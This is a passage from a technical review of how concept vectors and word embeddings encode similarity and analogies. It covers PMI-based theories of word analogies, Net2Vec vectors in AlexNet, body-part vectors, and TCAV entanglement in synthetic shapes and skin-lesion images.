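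Pennington, Socher and Manning, who introduced GloVe, conjectured in 2014 that analogies correspond to equal co-occurrence ratios. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst proved this in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) for word2vec vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly. If the ratios match, the difference between the two offsets has a dot product of zero with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has that property, so the offsets are equal. Conversely, equal offsets imply equal ratios.

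### How often the pair itself occurs

The ratio condition involves every word in the vocabulary, which makes it hard to check. Ethayarajh and colleagues also derived a condition that involves only the words in the analogy. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [ p(x | y) p(y | x) ]

They then show that the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as their csPMI rises. If the same offset separates every capital from its country, all the pairs are the same distance apart, so they must have the same csPMI.

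The derivation makes the strong assumptions that the vectors fit the PMI table exactly, that word vectors and context vectors have the same geometry up to scale, and that every word is equally likely to appear near another copy of itself. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, also objected that equal opposite sides do not guarantee a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The current version of the theorem adds the condition that the four words lie in one plane, but this still does not guarantee a parallelogram. For example, the points a = (0, 0), b = (1, 1), c = (3, 1) and d = (4, 0) lie in a plane and both pairs of opposite sides are equal, yet the offset from a to b is (1, 1) and the offset from c to d is (1, −1). Equal csPMI is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an exact analogy under these assumptions.

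The evidence from Wikipedia is moderately good. Across the fourteen relations of the Google set, accuracy was higher where csPMI varied less between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. The variance was 0.3 for the capitals of well-known countries and 4.0 for currencies, the relation with the lowest accuracy. But currencies are also rare. The median country-currency pair occurred together 19 times, compared with 3,436.5 times for the median pair of a well-known country and its capital. PMI estimates from so few cases are noisy, and rarity could explain both the high variance and the errors.

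For randomly chosen pairs of words, the correlation between squared distance and negative csPMI was 0.50. Ethayarajh and colleagues take this to justify using distance to measure dissimilarity. But csPMI is high for words that appear near each other, such as coffee and cup, and low for synonyms that rarely appear in the same passage. If the relation were exactly linear, distance would measure relatedness instead of similarity.

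A 2020 experiment also counts against the idea that analogies depend on how often the two words of a pair occur together. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as king and queen, and trained embeddings on the remaining text. The analogies largely held. Without those sentences, the pair's csPMI is minus infinity and the theorem no longer applies, so the regularity must come mostly from the other words that appear near each word.

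### Splitting the gap into errors

Allen and Hospedales did not assume that the ratios match. They derived an exact expression for the gap between king minus man plus woman and queen. For each context c, the gap in the PMI rows is the sum of three terms:

- **Paraphrase error.** This is log [ p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman) ]. It compares the words found near "queen" and "man" when both appear in the same stretch of text with the words found near "king" and "woman" when both appear.
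- **Conditional independence error.** Among the places where c occurs, "king" and "woman" may appear together more often than they would if they were independent. The error is the logarithm of that excess, minus the same quantity for "queen" and "man".
- **Independence error.** This makes the same comparison over the whole text, without regard to c, and has the opposite sign.

The three add up to log [ p(c | queen) p(c | man) / (p(c | king) p(c | woman)) ], which is zero exactly when the ratio condition holds for c. This identity holds for any four words, including unrelated ones, so it can't by itself explain why the gap is small for king and queen.

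Allen and Hospedales define "man is to king as woman is to queen" to mean that "queen" and "man" together paraphrase "king" and "woman" together, so that both pairs predict the same surrounding words. This definition makes the paraphrase error small. Each of the two independence errors is a difference between terms of the same form, so those terms can partly cancel. In a small sample of Wikipedia text, the total error was smaller for "queen" than for the other candidate words. That is only one analogy, and Ethayarajh and colleagues object that Allen and Hospedales offer no systematic evidence that real analogies fit the definition.

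The constant log k cancels in an analogy because each side has two words, but it leaves an error when the sum of "man" and "royal" is compared with "king" alone. The argument also covers explicit vectors of PMI values, since it doesn't depend on a neural network. It also shows that the arithmetic can work for the wrong reason, because large errors may cancel or most of the gap may disappear when the full PMI rows are compressed into a few hundred entries.

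### Words as bundles of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why so many ratios match. It treats each word as a set of attributes, such as royal or not and female or male, and assumes that each attribute affects the surrounding words independently. In the simplest version of the model, each attribute multiplies the ratio inside the PMI, M(i, j) = p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)), by 1 + s if words i and j share the attribute's value and by 1 − s if they don't. Each attribute has its own strength s, between 0 and 1.

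The ratio condition then holds exactly, because changing a word's royalty changes its co-occurrences by a factor that doesn't depend on its gender. The model also makes it possible to follow what happens as an embedding gets more entries. The best embedding with K entries uses the K leading eigenvectors of the table M, which are the patterns across words that account for most of the table. With two attributes there are four patterns. One is constant, one follows royalty, one follows gender, and one follows the product of the two. If the strengths are 0.64 for royalty and 0.25 for gender, the vectors are, up to a common scale:

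| Word | Constant | Royalty | Gender | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| man | 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| woman | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| king | 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| queen | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

An embedding with two entries keeps only the first two columns, so king and queen are both (1, 0.8), and man and woman are both (1, −0.8). King minus man plus woman is then (1, 0.8), which matches king and queen equally. With three entries, the result is (1, 0.8, 0.5), which matches only queen. With all four, it is (1, 0.8, 0.5, −1.2). Queen's last entry is 0.4, and the nearest word is now king, so the added co-occurrence information has made the analogy fail.

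Taking logarithms removes the problem because it turns each product into a sum with one term for each attribute. The table of PMI values therefore has no product pattern. In this model, the parallelogram is exact for any set of strengths and stays exact as the embedding grows.

Korchinski and colleagues tested this on co-occurrence counts for 10,000 words from Wikipedia, using the Google analogy questions. Embeddings built from log M were more accurate than those from M, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of entries rose, as predicted. The eigenvalues of the real PMI table also varied widely. This contradicts an older theory by Arora and colleagues, in which word vectors point evenly in all directions and the leading eigenvalues should be equal.

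They also repeated the removal experiment, this time setting the entries for the pairs in a relation to zero in the PMI table. Accuracy barely changed, because in the model these pairs fill only a small share of the table. With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 entries, and only 256 of those entries, or 0.4 per cent, belong to pairs that differ in gender alone. The other entries still carry the effect of gender. In simulations with twelve attributes, analogies remained accurate even after Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85 per cent of the words and added noise.

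The tests show that Wikipedia text resembles the model in several respects, but they don't identify the attributes of actual words or check that those attributes act independently. Korchinski and colleagues note that the model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form a hierarchy.

### What compression does

The PMI table has a practical flaw that the model avoids by assuming every pair of words sometimes occurs together. In real text most pairs never do, and Korchinski and colleagues had to add 0.01 to each ratio before taking logarithms. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, show how much this matters. They approximated word2vec's training objective by a simpler one that they could solve exactly, and found that its vectors factorise a different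 table. If r is the ratio p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)), the entries are

2(r − 1) / (r + 1)

This is close to log r when r is near 1, but it always stays between −2 and 2, so pairs that never occur together can't dominate the fit. They compared the resulting vectors with word2vec and two older methods, using 200 entries per vector and two billion words of Wikipedia. One of the older methods, positive PMI, replaces negative values with zero. MEN and WordSim-353 are the two sets of human ratings that mix similarity with relatedness, and higher scores mean closer agreement with those ratings.

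| Vectors | Analogies correct (%) | MEN | WordSim-353 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| word2vec | 68.0 | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Factorised bounded table | 66.3 | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Factorised positive PMI | 50.6 | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorised PMI | 8.4 | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The bounded table nearly reproduces word2vec's scores, which supports the theory. The positive PMI row matters more for the question of similarity, because it shows that two embeddings can match human ratings about equally well and still differ widely on analogies. The positive PMI vectors agree with the ratings almost exactly as well as word2vec's do, but answer 17 percentage points fewer analogies.

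Karkada and colleagues examined about thirty word pairs for each relation and found that the offsets consisted of one strong shared direction plus what looked like random noise. As the embedding gained entries, it first captured more of the shared direction and later mostly more noise. This noise made the parallelograms worse, but accuracy could remain high because the words also moved further apart, leaving fewer wrong answers near the right one.

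### Interactions and circles

In the attribute model, the product column, which represents the interaction between attributes, prevents the four words from forming an exact parallelogram. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study the same kind of interaction in networks trained on labelled examples. In their example of coloured shapes, the interaction is the part of the difference between squares and circles that changes with colour. If ν is the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of the attribute, the cosine between the two offsets is (1 − ν) / (1 + ν). In the table above, the squared entries give ν = 0.16/0.64 = 0.25 for royalty, so the offsets from man to king and from woman to queen have a cosine of 0.6.

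For a simple linear network, they prove that training ends at the same formula, with ν replaced by the geometric mean of one value for the inputs and one for the labels. If either the inputs or the labels contain no interaction, the offsets end up exactly parallel. Labels that give shape and colour separately meet this condition, but when Yang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on pictures of simple objects, the cosine levelled off well below 1. Part of their explanation is that the nonlinear step in each layer makes the offsets less parallel. They found signs of this in a current image network, DINOv3, and a language model, Gemma 4.

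Attributes with a continuous range produce other shapes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often the names of two months occur together in Wikipedia depends mainly on the time between the months. They proved that this symmetry places the months on a closed loop in calendar order, and they observed the loop in word embeddings and inside large language models. The loop remained when they removed all co-occurrences between months, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season.

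On such a loop, the vectors preserve the similarity between neighbouring months, but analogy arithmetic fails. On a perfect circle, the offset from January to February points in the opposite direction to the offset from July to August, so adding the January-to-February offset to July gives a point closer to June than to August. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends this line of work to hierarchies such as dog and animal, which the attribute model left out.

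### Regular use and regular meaning

According to all these accounts, the arithmetic works when replacing one word with another changes the surrounding words in a consistent way. A relation can be regular in meaning without having that effect. Every country has the same relation to its currency, but most texts about Angola never mention the kwanza. "Open is to closed as high is to low" is a reasonable analogy, but Ethayarajh and colleagues expect it to fail because all four words have several meanings, and each word's counts combine its different meanings.

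Even when the arithmetic works, the cosines can vary, as in the earlier example with a stretched gender axis. In the attribute model, each attribute's strength determines how far its axis stretches. With three entries, king has a cosine of 0.74 with queen and 0.32 with man, and swapping the strengths of royalty and gender swaps the two cosines. An attribute's strength measures how much it changes the words nearby, which may have little to do with how much it matters to a word's meaning.

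## Net2Vec: objects and body parts in image networks

Word embeddings get their geometry from counts of which words appear together. An image classifier learns from photographs and the names of the objects in them, so it is less obvious why its concept vectors should place related concepts close together or support analogy arithmetic. Fong and Vedaldi reported signs of both in 2018, using a method called Net2Vec. Their results may reflect what the concepts mean, but they could also come from the pictures, the labels or the way the method trains its vectors.

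### From labelled pixels to vectors

The examples come from BRODEN, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled from five older image datasets for *Network Dissection*. Its labels cover scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms so that each label corresponds to an English word, and kept only labels with at least ten pictures. A program added the colour labels by giving every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels. In their example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

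Fong and Vedaldi used 1,189 of these concepts. BRODEN has masks for 682 of them, marking the pixels that show each concept. Scenes and textures have labels only for whole pictures.

The examples below come from the fifth and last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A convolutional layer is a set of filters, each of which responds to one visual pattern wherever it appears in the picture. Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* that this layer has 256 filters and a grid of 13 by 13 positions. Each position has one activation per filter, so the latent space has 256 dimensions.

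The segmentation version of the method learns to outline a concept. For "dog", it works like this:

1. Run all the pictures through the network. For each filter, find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions, and ignore everything weaker.
2. At each position, multiply what is left of each filter's activation by a weight and add up the 256 products.
3. Convert the sum into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that this position shows a dog.
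4. Compare the estimates with the masks and adjust the weights to reduce the errors. Dog pixels are rare, so errors on them count for more.

The 256 final weights are the concept vector. The classification version only learns to tell whether a picture contains a dog, and it gets no information about where the dog is. It averages each filter's activation over the whole grid, which reduces a picture to 256 numbers, and again learns one weight per filter. Half of its training pictures contain a dog.

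The threshold in the first step leaves an average of only 256 × 0.005, or about 1.3, filters active at each position. Two concepts will therefore tend to get similar segmentation vectors if the same few filters respond strongly to both.

Fong and Vedaldi list some filters that each pick out several concepts. Filter 109 responds to dogs and cats, and filter 66 to horses, sheep and cows. But filter 32 responds to pool tables, swimming pools and aquariums, and filter 248 to bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and paisley. The shared features are presumably large blue or green surfaces for filter 32 and curved lines for filter 248. Shared filters can therefore produce similar vectors for concepts that have little in common except their appearance.

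### Dog, cat, muzzle and paw

In Net2Vec, the concepts closest to "dog" were cat and horse (cosines of 0.81 and 0.73) when the vectors were learned for segmentation, and muzzle and paw (0.73 and 0.65) when they were learned for classification. Both sets of vectors came from the same network, layer and image collection.

The reason is that a positive example is a whole picture in classification but a single position within a picture in segmentation. Suppose that every picture with a dog also showed a muzzle, and that no other picture did. The two classification tasks would then have the same labels, so training would give the same vector for "dog" and "muzzle", although the words mean different things. In segmentation, the labels would still differ, because a position on the dog's back is a positive example for "dog" and a negative one for "muzzle".

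A classifier for "dog" can rely heavily on filters that respond to both dogs and cats, because mistaking cats for dogs adds few errors overall. Positions on cats are negative examples for "dog", which should push the two vectors apart, but they are a tiny share of all the negative positions. Most of the others show walls, roads, furniture and sky.

Fong and Vedaldi also sorted all the vectors into groups of neighbours with a standard clustering algorithm, k-means. Before doing so they "whitened" the vectors, which means rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. This changes the angles, so the groups need not match the cosines, but they show the same split between the two tasks:

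| Vectors | The group that contains "dog" |
| --- | --- |
| Segmentation | ear, neck, tail, muzzle, dog, cat, horse, sheep, cow, animal, fur, elephant |
| Classification | head, leg, torso, eye, ear, nose, neck, tail, muzzle, paw, dog, cat |

In the classification space, horse, sheep and cow are in a different group, along with rope, snow, hoof and cage. A two-dimensional map of twenty object classes similarly shows outdoor animals apart from cats and dogs, and birds near aeroplanes. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that classification vectors seem more sensitive to context.

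The segmentation group also includes things that are related but not similar, such as animals and their ears, tails and muzzles. BRODEN allows several labels per pixel, so every pixel on a dog's muzzle can also be a positive example for "dog". Outlining a concept reduces the influence of things elsewhere in the picture, but not the influence of overlapping labels.

Other groups make less sense. Pool table is grouped with swimming pool and aquarium, as the list of filters would suggest. Synonyms are the easiest test of whether similar concepts get similar vectors, and the singular and plural of a word should be just as easy. But "cloud" is in a group with sky, white and blue, while "clouds" is in a miscellaneous group of more than a hundred concepts, including microwave, bread and rifle. That group also contains "finger", but not "hand".

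Noise is a likely cause. Fong and Vedaldi compared each segmentation vector with the best single filter for its concept. The concepts on which the vector did worse were mostly very small, filling about 1 per cent of the picture on average (less than two of the grid's 169 positions), or had very few examples. When a concept has so little data, its vector may depend more on which pictures were in the collection than on the concept, and in that case we can learn very little from a low cosine with a related concept.

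In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) found that backgrounds affect segmentation vectors too. They trained Net2Vec vectors on the original photographs for seven image networks, then tested them on objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto other scenes. They scored the vectors by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted outline and the true mask overlap, divided by the area that either of them covers. In indoor scenes, the score for cats was 8.4 per cent higher than on an average background, while the scores for cows and aeroplanes were 19 and 20 per cent lower, respectively. Part of this variation reflects how difficult a scene is, as machinery, for instance, lowered the scores of nearly all objects, but difficulty alone can't explain why indoor scenes raised the score for cats.

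Dog and cat are close, and shared filters for furry, four-legged animals explain this better than the fact that people photograph both at home. The score for dogs was 7.6 per cent lower in indoor scenes, which counts against the second explanation.

Schwalbe and colleagues then trained new vectors on pictures with random backgrounds. These vectors outlined objects in ordinary photographs about as well as the old ones but pointed in clearly different directions. Good performance therefore doesn't determine a unique vector for a concept. Two researchers could each have a vector that finds dogs reliably, yet get different cosines between "dog" and "cat" because they trained on different pictures.

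The scale of each filter is also arbitrary, as with the stretched gender axis in word embeddings. If someone multiplied the output of one AlexNet filter by 5 and divided the next layer's weights for that filter by 5, the network's outputs would stay exactly the same. But the filter's weight in a classification vector would have to be a fifth as large to have the same effect, which would change the cosines between concepts.

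### Grass plus blue minus green

Fong and Vedaldi also tried analogy arithmetic. Using segmentation vectors from the same AlexNet layer, they found that the concept nearest to grass + blue − green was sky, with a cosine of 0.17. Similarly, grass − green was near earth and path, and tree − wood was near plant. These answers are plausible, but a few chosen examples don't give an accuracy rate, which the word-analogy tests at least provided.

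A cosine of 0.17 is very small. If the 682 concept vectors were independent random directions in 256 dimensions, the cosine between any two would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√256, or 0.0625. The largest of 682 such values is typically a little over three standard deviations above zero, so the best match for any given vector would have a cosine of about 0.20 on average. It would be 0.17 or more about nine times in ten.

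So the size of the cosine is no evidence that the arithmetic works. The ranking still needs an explanation, because "sky" came first, ahead of concepts such as "bathtub" and "staircase". With random directions, the chance that one particular concept comes first is 1 in 682, or about 0.15 per cent.

That figure overstates the evidence because it applies only to a single question with one right answer fixed in advance. Readers would probably have accepted "cloud", "sea", "water" or "lake" as well. With five acceptable answers, the chance of a hit is 0.7 per cent. Over 100 such sums on random vectors, the chance of at least one hit would be about one half. Nobody outside the project can know how many sums Fong and Vedaldi tried, which is a common problem with chosen examples.

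There is also a simpler way for sky to come first. As in the word tests, the cosine of a candidate with the result depends on a sum of three cosines:

cos(sky, grass) + cos(sky, blue) − cos(sky, green)

The reported cosine is this sum divided by the length of grass + blue − green. If the three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, that length is √3, or 1.73, so the sum must be 0.17 × 1.73, or 0.29. If grass and green have a cosine of 0.5 and the other pairs are still at right angles, the length is √2 and the sum is only 0.24. In both cases, a cosine of less than 0.3 between sky and blue would be enough to produce the reported value, even if grass and green contributed nothing.

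The same calculation suggests that the search excluded the concepts in the question, as the word-analogy tests did. If the three vectors were at right angles, grass and blue would each have a cosine of 1/1.73, or 0.58, with the result, and both would rank well above sky.

It is easy to construct a case in which the arithmetic gives the right answer although the offsets have nothing in common. Suppose a network has four filters, for blades of grass, green, blue and smooth surfaces. Let the concept vectors be

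- grass = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- green = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- blue = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- sky = (0, 0, 1, 1)

Then grass + blue − green = (1, 0, 1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.5 with sky. Sky scores this well only because both vectors contain blue. The offset from green to grass is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the offset from blue to sky is (0, 0, 0, 1). These offsets are at right angles, so the vectors don't represent a shared relation "is the typical colour of".

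BRODEN's labels make this likely. The program that named the colours labels much of a clear sky "blue", so "sky" and "blue" share many positive pixels, and training should give them similar vectors. Fong and Vedaldi's clusters in the segmentation space fit this explanation. They group sky with blue and white, grass with earth, path, sand and patio, and tree with plant, bush and green. The answers to grass minus green and tree minus wood were therefore already close to the starting concept before the subtraction.

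A proper test would use a list of objects with typical colours, such as snow and white or road and grey, and compare the full sum with simpler rules. One rule would return the nearest neighbour of the colour alone, as Linzen did with words. If "blue" alone already gives "sky", the vectors for "grass" and "green" aren't needed to get that answer.

By the same calculation, the nearest neighbours are too similar for random directions to explain. The cosine of 0.81 between dog and cat is 13 standard deviations above what random directions would give, and the cosine of 0.65 between dog and paw is more than 10 above. But independent random directions are a weak baseline here, because the vectors all come from the same network and the same pictures, and may share a component unrelated to any particular concept.

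A stricter comparison uses fake concepts. For language models, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes vectors for "pseudo-concepts", each computed from 90 randomly chosen texts. Between two neighbouring layers, these vectors had the same cosines as the vectors for real concepts, 0.88 to 0.90, so the high values were a property of the network and not evidence that a concept keeps its direction. For BRODEN, one could train vectors on masks taken from randomly chosen other pictures and measure the cosines between those vectors. The value of 0.81 is clearly not an accident, but until someone runs this comparison, it's unclear how much of it is specific to dogs and cats.

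### Comparing whole tables

Fong and Vedaldi also compared 24 whole embedding spaces, using a similarity matrix for each. Two of the spaces, made from WordNet and word2vec, use no image data, so their similarities can serve as a reference. The comparison covers all 125,250 pairs of the 501 concepts that have masks in BRODEN and appear in both WordNet and the word2vec vocabulary.

WordNet has no vectors of its own, so Fong and Vedaldi built them from its hierarchy. They collected the 1,664 nodes on the paths from the top of the hierarchy to the BRODEN concepts. They gave each concept a vector with one entry per node, 1 if the node is on the concept's path and 0 otherwise, and scaled the vector to length 1. The cosine between two concepts is therefore the number of nodes their paths share, divided by the geometric mean of the number of nodes on each path.

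In a shortened hierarchy, the path for dog might be entity > animal > carnivore > dog, and the path for cat might be entity > animal > carnivore > cat. They share three of four nodes, so the cosine between their vectors is 0.75. The path for car, entity > artefact > vehicle > car, shares only the top node with the other two, so its cosine with each is 0.25.

A muzzle is a part of a dog but not a kind of dog, so the two share only some very general nodes, and their closeness in the classification space would count as an error. The word2vec vectors lean more towards relatedness, but they are rather weak because Fong and Vedaldi gave them 100 entries each and trained them on the first 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia, far less text than the original word2vec experiments used.

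The measure that Fong and Vedaldi used, the sum of squared differences between two matrices, can reward the wrong space. Take five concepts, of which only dog and cat share more than the top node. One of the ten WordNet cosines is then 0.75 and the other nine are 0.25. Now consider two networks:

- Network A has a cosine of 0.50 for dog and cat and 0 for every other pair.
- Network B has a cosine of 0.25 for every pair.

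Network A's values are in exactly the right order, with the right gaps between them, but each is 0.25 too low, so the sum of squared differences is 10 × 0.0625, or 0.625. Network B has no information about similarity and does not distinguish a cat from a car, but it gets only one pair wrong, so its sum is 0.25. By this measure, Network B is closer to WordNet.

The example is artificial, but the overall levels are likely to differ. All nouns in WordNet descend from "entity", so any two have a cosine above zero, whereas unrelated vectors in a 256-dimensional latent space can easily have cosines near or below zero. The measure works better for comparing image networks with each other, because their cosines are more likely to be on the same scale. Showing that a network's concept vectors follow WordNet would call for a rank correlation, with shuffled labels as the baseline.

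### Arms, hands, legs, feet and eyes

According to Schwalbe, Net2Vec's segmentation vectors for parts of objects reached an average intersection over union below 0.05, which a classifier could match by marking the whole picture as the concept. Cosines between vectors that barely detect their concepts are weak evidence of how similar the concepts are. Schwalbe's 2021 study therefore improved the training before comparing the vectors for five body parts.

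The main changes were a new measure of error, based directly on the overlap between the predicted outline and the mask, and a different optimiser with smaller batches and a higher learning rate. Schwalbe also dropped the 0.5 per cent threshold after finding that it made no difference. The new vectors detected parts much better. Hands and feet remained difficult to detect in AlexNet and VGG16, the two smaller networks, but Mask R-CNN, a large object detector, did considerably better.

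Schwalbe trained vectors for leg, arm, foot, hand and eye at several layers of each network, repeated the training five times on different portions of the data, and averaged the cosines. No average was negative. Hand was relatively close to arm, and foot to leg, while eye was the furthest from the rest. The concepts were less similar to one another in later layers. Schwalbe calls these relations intuitive.

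They are also what one would expect from how the masks were drawn. The photographs came from MS COCO, a large public collection whose annotators had marked people's joints and eyes as points but had not outlined their limbs. Schwalbe drew the arm and leg masks as lines between joints, and the eye masks as dots. Hands and feet have no points in these annotations, so Schwalbe used dots at the wrist and the ankle. The width of every line and dot was 2.5 per cent of the person's estimated height, or of the picture's height where no estimate was possible.

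The arm line ends at the wrist, where the hand dot is centred. The dot is as wide as the line, so at least half of its area lies on the line, and at least half of the pixels that count as "hand" also count as "arm". The same is true of foot and leg. The eye dots are far from these lines unless the person raises a hand to their face.

The coarse grid makes the overlap worse. Schwalbe resized the pictures for AlexNet to 224 by 224 pixels, so each of the 13 by 13 positions in the last convolutional layer corresponds to a square about 17 pixels wide. The dot for a person as tall as the picture is less than 6 pixels wide. The hand and the end of the arm will usually share a position, and its activation vector serves as a positive example for both concepts.

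Overlapping masks therefore predict the whole reported order, with hand near arm, foot near leg, and eye on its own. Similarity in meaning would also place arm near leg, since both are jointed limbs, and hand near foot. These pairs can help distinguish the two explanations because their masks rarely overlap, but the closeness Schwalbe highlights is between parts of the same limb, not between different limbs.

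Some evidence suggests that the dots don't fully explain why eyes are grouped apart from limbs. BRODEN's masks outline body parts as areas, with no dots at the wrists, yet Fong and Vedaldi's segmentation groups still place leg, torso, arm, hand and foot with person, and eye with head, nose, hair and mouth. But the parts in each group are also next to each other on the body, and each group has an odd member, "towel" with the limbs and "oar" with the face. People often hold towels and oars, which again suggests that the groups reflect what appears together in pictures.

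Schwalbe found that the cosines fell in later layers, which is harder to explain by overlap. Later layers have coarser grids, so more hands and arms should share a position there, and the cosines should rise. They may fall because later layers have filters that are more specific to particular body parts, which helps training separate concepts even when their masks touch. Overlap may therefore explain the order of the pairs within a layer, while something else determines the general level of the cosines.

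Schwalbe reads the absence of negative cosines as a sign that no two body parts exclude each other. A component shared by all five vectors would also explain it. The vectors probably share one that detects people, because each has to separate some part of a person from backgrounds such as roads, furniture and sky. If each vector is the sum of this shared component and an equally long component of its own, with all the components at right angles, any two of the vectors have a cosine of 0.5, however different the body parts are.

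Another experiment in the same study gives a sense of what counts as a high cosine. Schwalbe trained separate body-part vectors for people who appeared far away, at a middle distance and close up, and compared each with the vector for the same body part trained on all sizes. In the layers that worked best, the cosines were above 0.7. That is high, but two vectors for the same concept in the same layer could still be up to 45 degrees apart, even though one was trained on a subset of the other's pictures. The cosine of 0.73 between "dog" and "horse" is about as large as some of these same-concept cosines, although it comes from a different network and dataset.

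Adding the concept "watch" could help separate position from meaning. A wristwatch is very different from an arm, but it sits almost exactly where Schwalbe put the dots for hands. If the vector for "watch" were as close to "arm" as the vector for "hand" is, the closeness of "hand" and "arm" would be weak evidence of how the network represents bodies.

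## Red triangles and skin lesions: concept vectors that reflect the dataset

A researcher can make a CAV from a folder of example pictures without outlining the objects in them. In Kim and colleagues' method, the folder for "striped" might hold 30 photographs from a search engine, and a batch of random photographs serves as the negative set. The CAV points towards the striped examples.

Their method, testing with CAVs (TCAV), then measures how much a concept matters to a class. The TCAV score of "striped" for "zebra" is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step along the CAV raises the network's output for "zebra". Since any two sets of pictures yield some CAV, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new random negative set each time. They keep only the concepts whose scores differ consistently from 0.5.

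None of this involves comparing two concepts. Kim and colleagues say that the CAVs for brown and black hair are far from orthogonal, but they give no table of cosines. They use cosines to sort pictures by how close their activations lie to a CAV. When they sorted pictures of stripes by closeness to "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted neckties by closeness to "model women", the top three were all worn by women. Pinstripes appear on chief executives' suits, though the two are not similar in meaning. Kim and colleagues suggest using such rankings to find biases in the example pictures.

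Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*. A CAV for one concept is entangled with a second concept if pictures showing the second concept score higher along the CAV than pictures without it. To test how entanglement arises, they used pictures whose contents they could control completely.

### Red triangles

Their synthetic dataset, Elements, consists of small images with four shapes each. In the simple version a shape is red, green or blue, is a square, circle, triangle or plus sign, and has a solid, spotted or striped texture. Nicolson and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to recognise combinations such as "striped triangles". They did this for three versions of the dataset, which differ only in how redness and triangles go together:

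- In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association.
- In the second, only triangles can be red, though triangles can also be green or blue. The cosine was slightly positive.
- In the third, every red shape is a triangle and every triangle is red. The cosine was almost as high as that between two CAVs for the same concept.

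Each result is an average over 30 CAVs per concept, trained on the same positive examples but different random negatives. "Red" and "triangle" mean the same thing in all three versions of the dataset, so human raters would give them the same similarity each time. The cosine rose from about zero to nearly its maximum because the images changed.

It is less clear how much of the change happened inside the network. Nicolson and colleagues drew each network's probe dataset from the version of the dataset they had trained it on. In the third version, positive examples of "red" and positive examples of "triangle" both contain four red triangles. The two classifiers therefore received the same kind of pictures, and would have ended up with nearly the same vector whatever the network had learned. Probing the third network with red squares and blue triangles, which were not in its training data, would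 show whether it had merged the two concepts.

The distinction matters because a researcher can quickly replace a probe dataset but usually can't retrain the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the concepts closest to "sidewalk" were bicycle, road and hedge. Nicolson and colleagues point out that many of their example pictures of hedges also show a path or a road. With photographs of hedges in open fields, "sidewalk" might well have had a different neighbour.

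Entanglement can also make TCAV scores misleading. Whether an image belongs to the class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles. In the first version, only those two concepts had high TCAV scores across several layers, but in the second, "red" also scored highly. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network was using redness, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle. More likely, the vector labelled "red" partly pointed towards triangles.

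### Colours that exclude each other

The CAVs for red, green and blue had negative cosines with one another. Nicolson and colleagues interpret this as the network encoding that a red shape can't be blue or green, so the vector for "red" also represents "not blue" and "not green". The cosines were less negative in a larger version of the dataset with six colours, and they suspect this is due to the number of colours.

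A little geometry predicts both findings without assuming that the network has learned anything about exclusion. Suppose the average activations for all-red, all-green and all-blue images are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles. Random images contain the three colours in equal amounts, so their average activation should be about (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting it gives

- red = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3)
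- green = (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3)

and the cosine between these is −0.5. The three differences must add up to zero, so they can't all point in similar directions. For k equally common colours the cosine is −1/(k − 1), or −0.2 for six colours.

The calculation holds for vectors that are differences between averages. Nicolson and colleagues used classifier normals, so it is only a rough guide to their numbers. But it gives a simpler explanation for the negative values, which requires only that the colours exclude each other in the pictures and that the negative set is a mixture of them.

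Kim and colleagues also use a variant for contrasting related concepts. To compare dotted, striped and meshed textures, they use pictures of the other two as the negative set for each texture. If the three averages are equally far apart, the cosines between the concept vectors are again −0.5, even if a person would call all three textures similar.

### Skin lesions

Nicolson and colleagues then applied CAVs to the diagnosis of melanoma from photographs of skin. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, which it did well, and made CAVs for twelve clinical concepts that experts had labelled in a second dataset. The labels are grouped by feature, so that the vascular structures in a lesion, for example, can be regular, irregular or absent.

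The classifiers behind the clinical CAVs were poor when random pictures served as negatives, with accuracies of 50 to 65 per cent. Nicolson and colleagues therefore tried using pictures labelled "absent" for the concept's family as negatives instead, and accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. Classifiers for photographic artefacts, namely rulers, dark corners and dark borders, reached 80 to 90 per cent.

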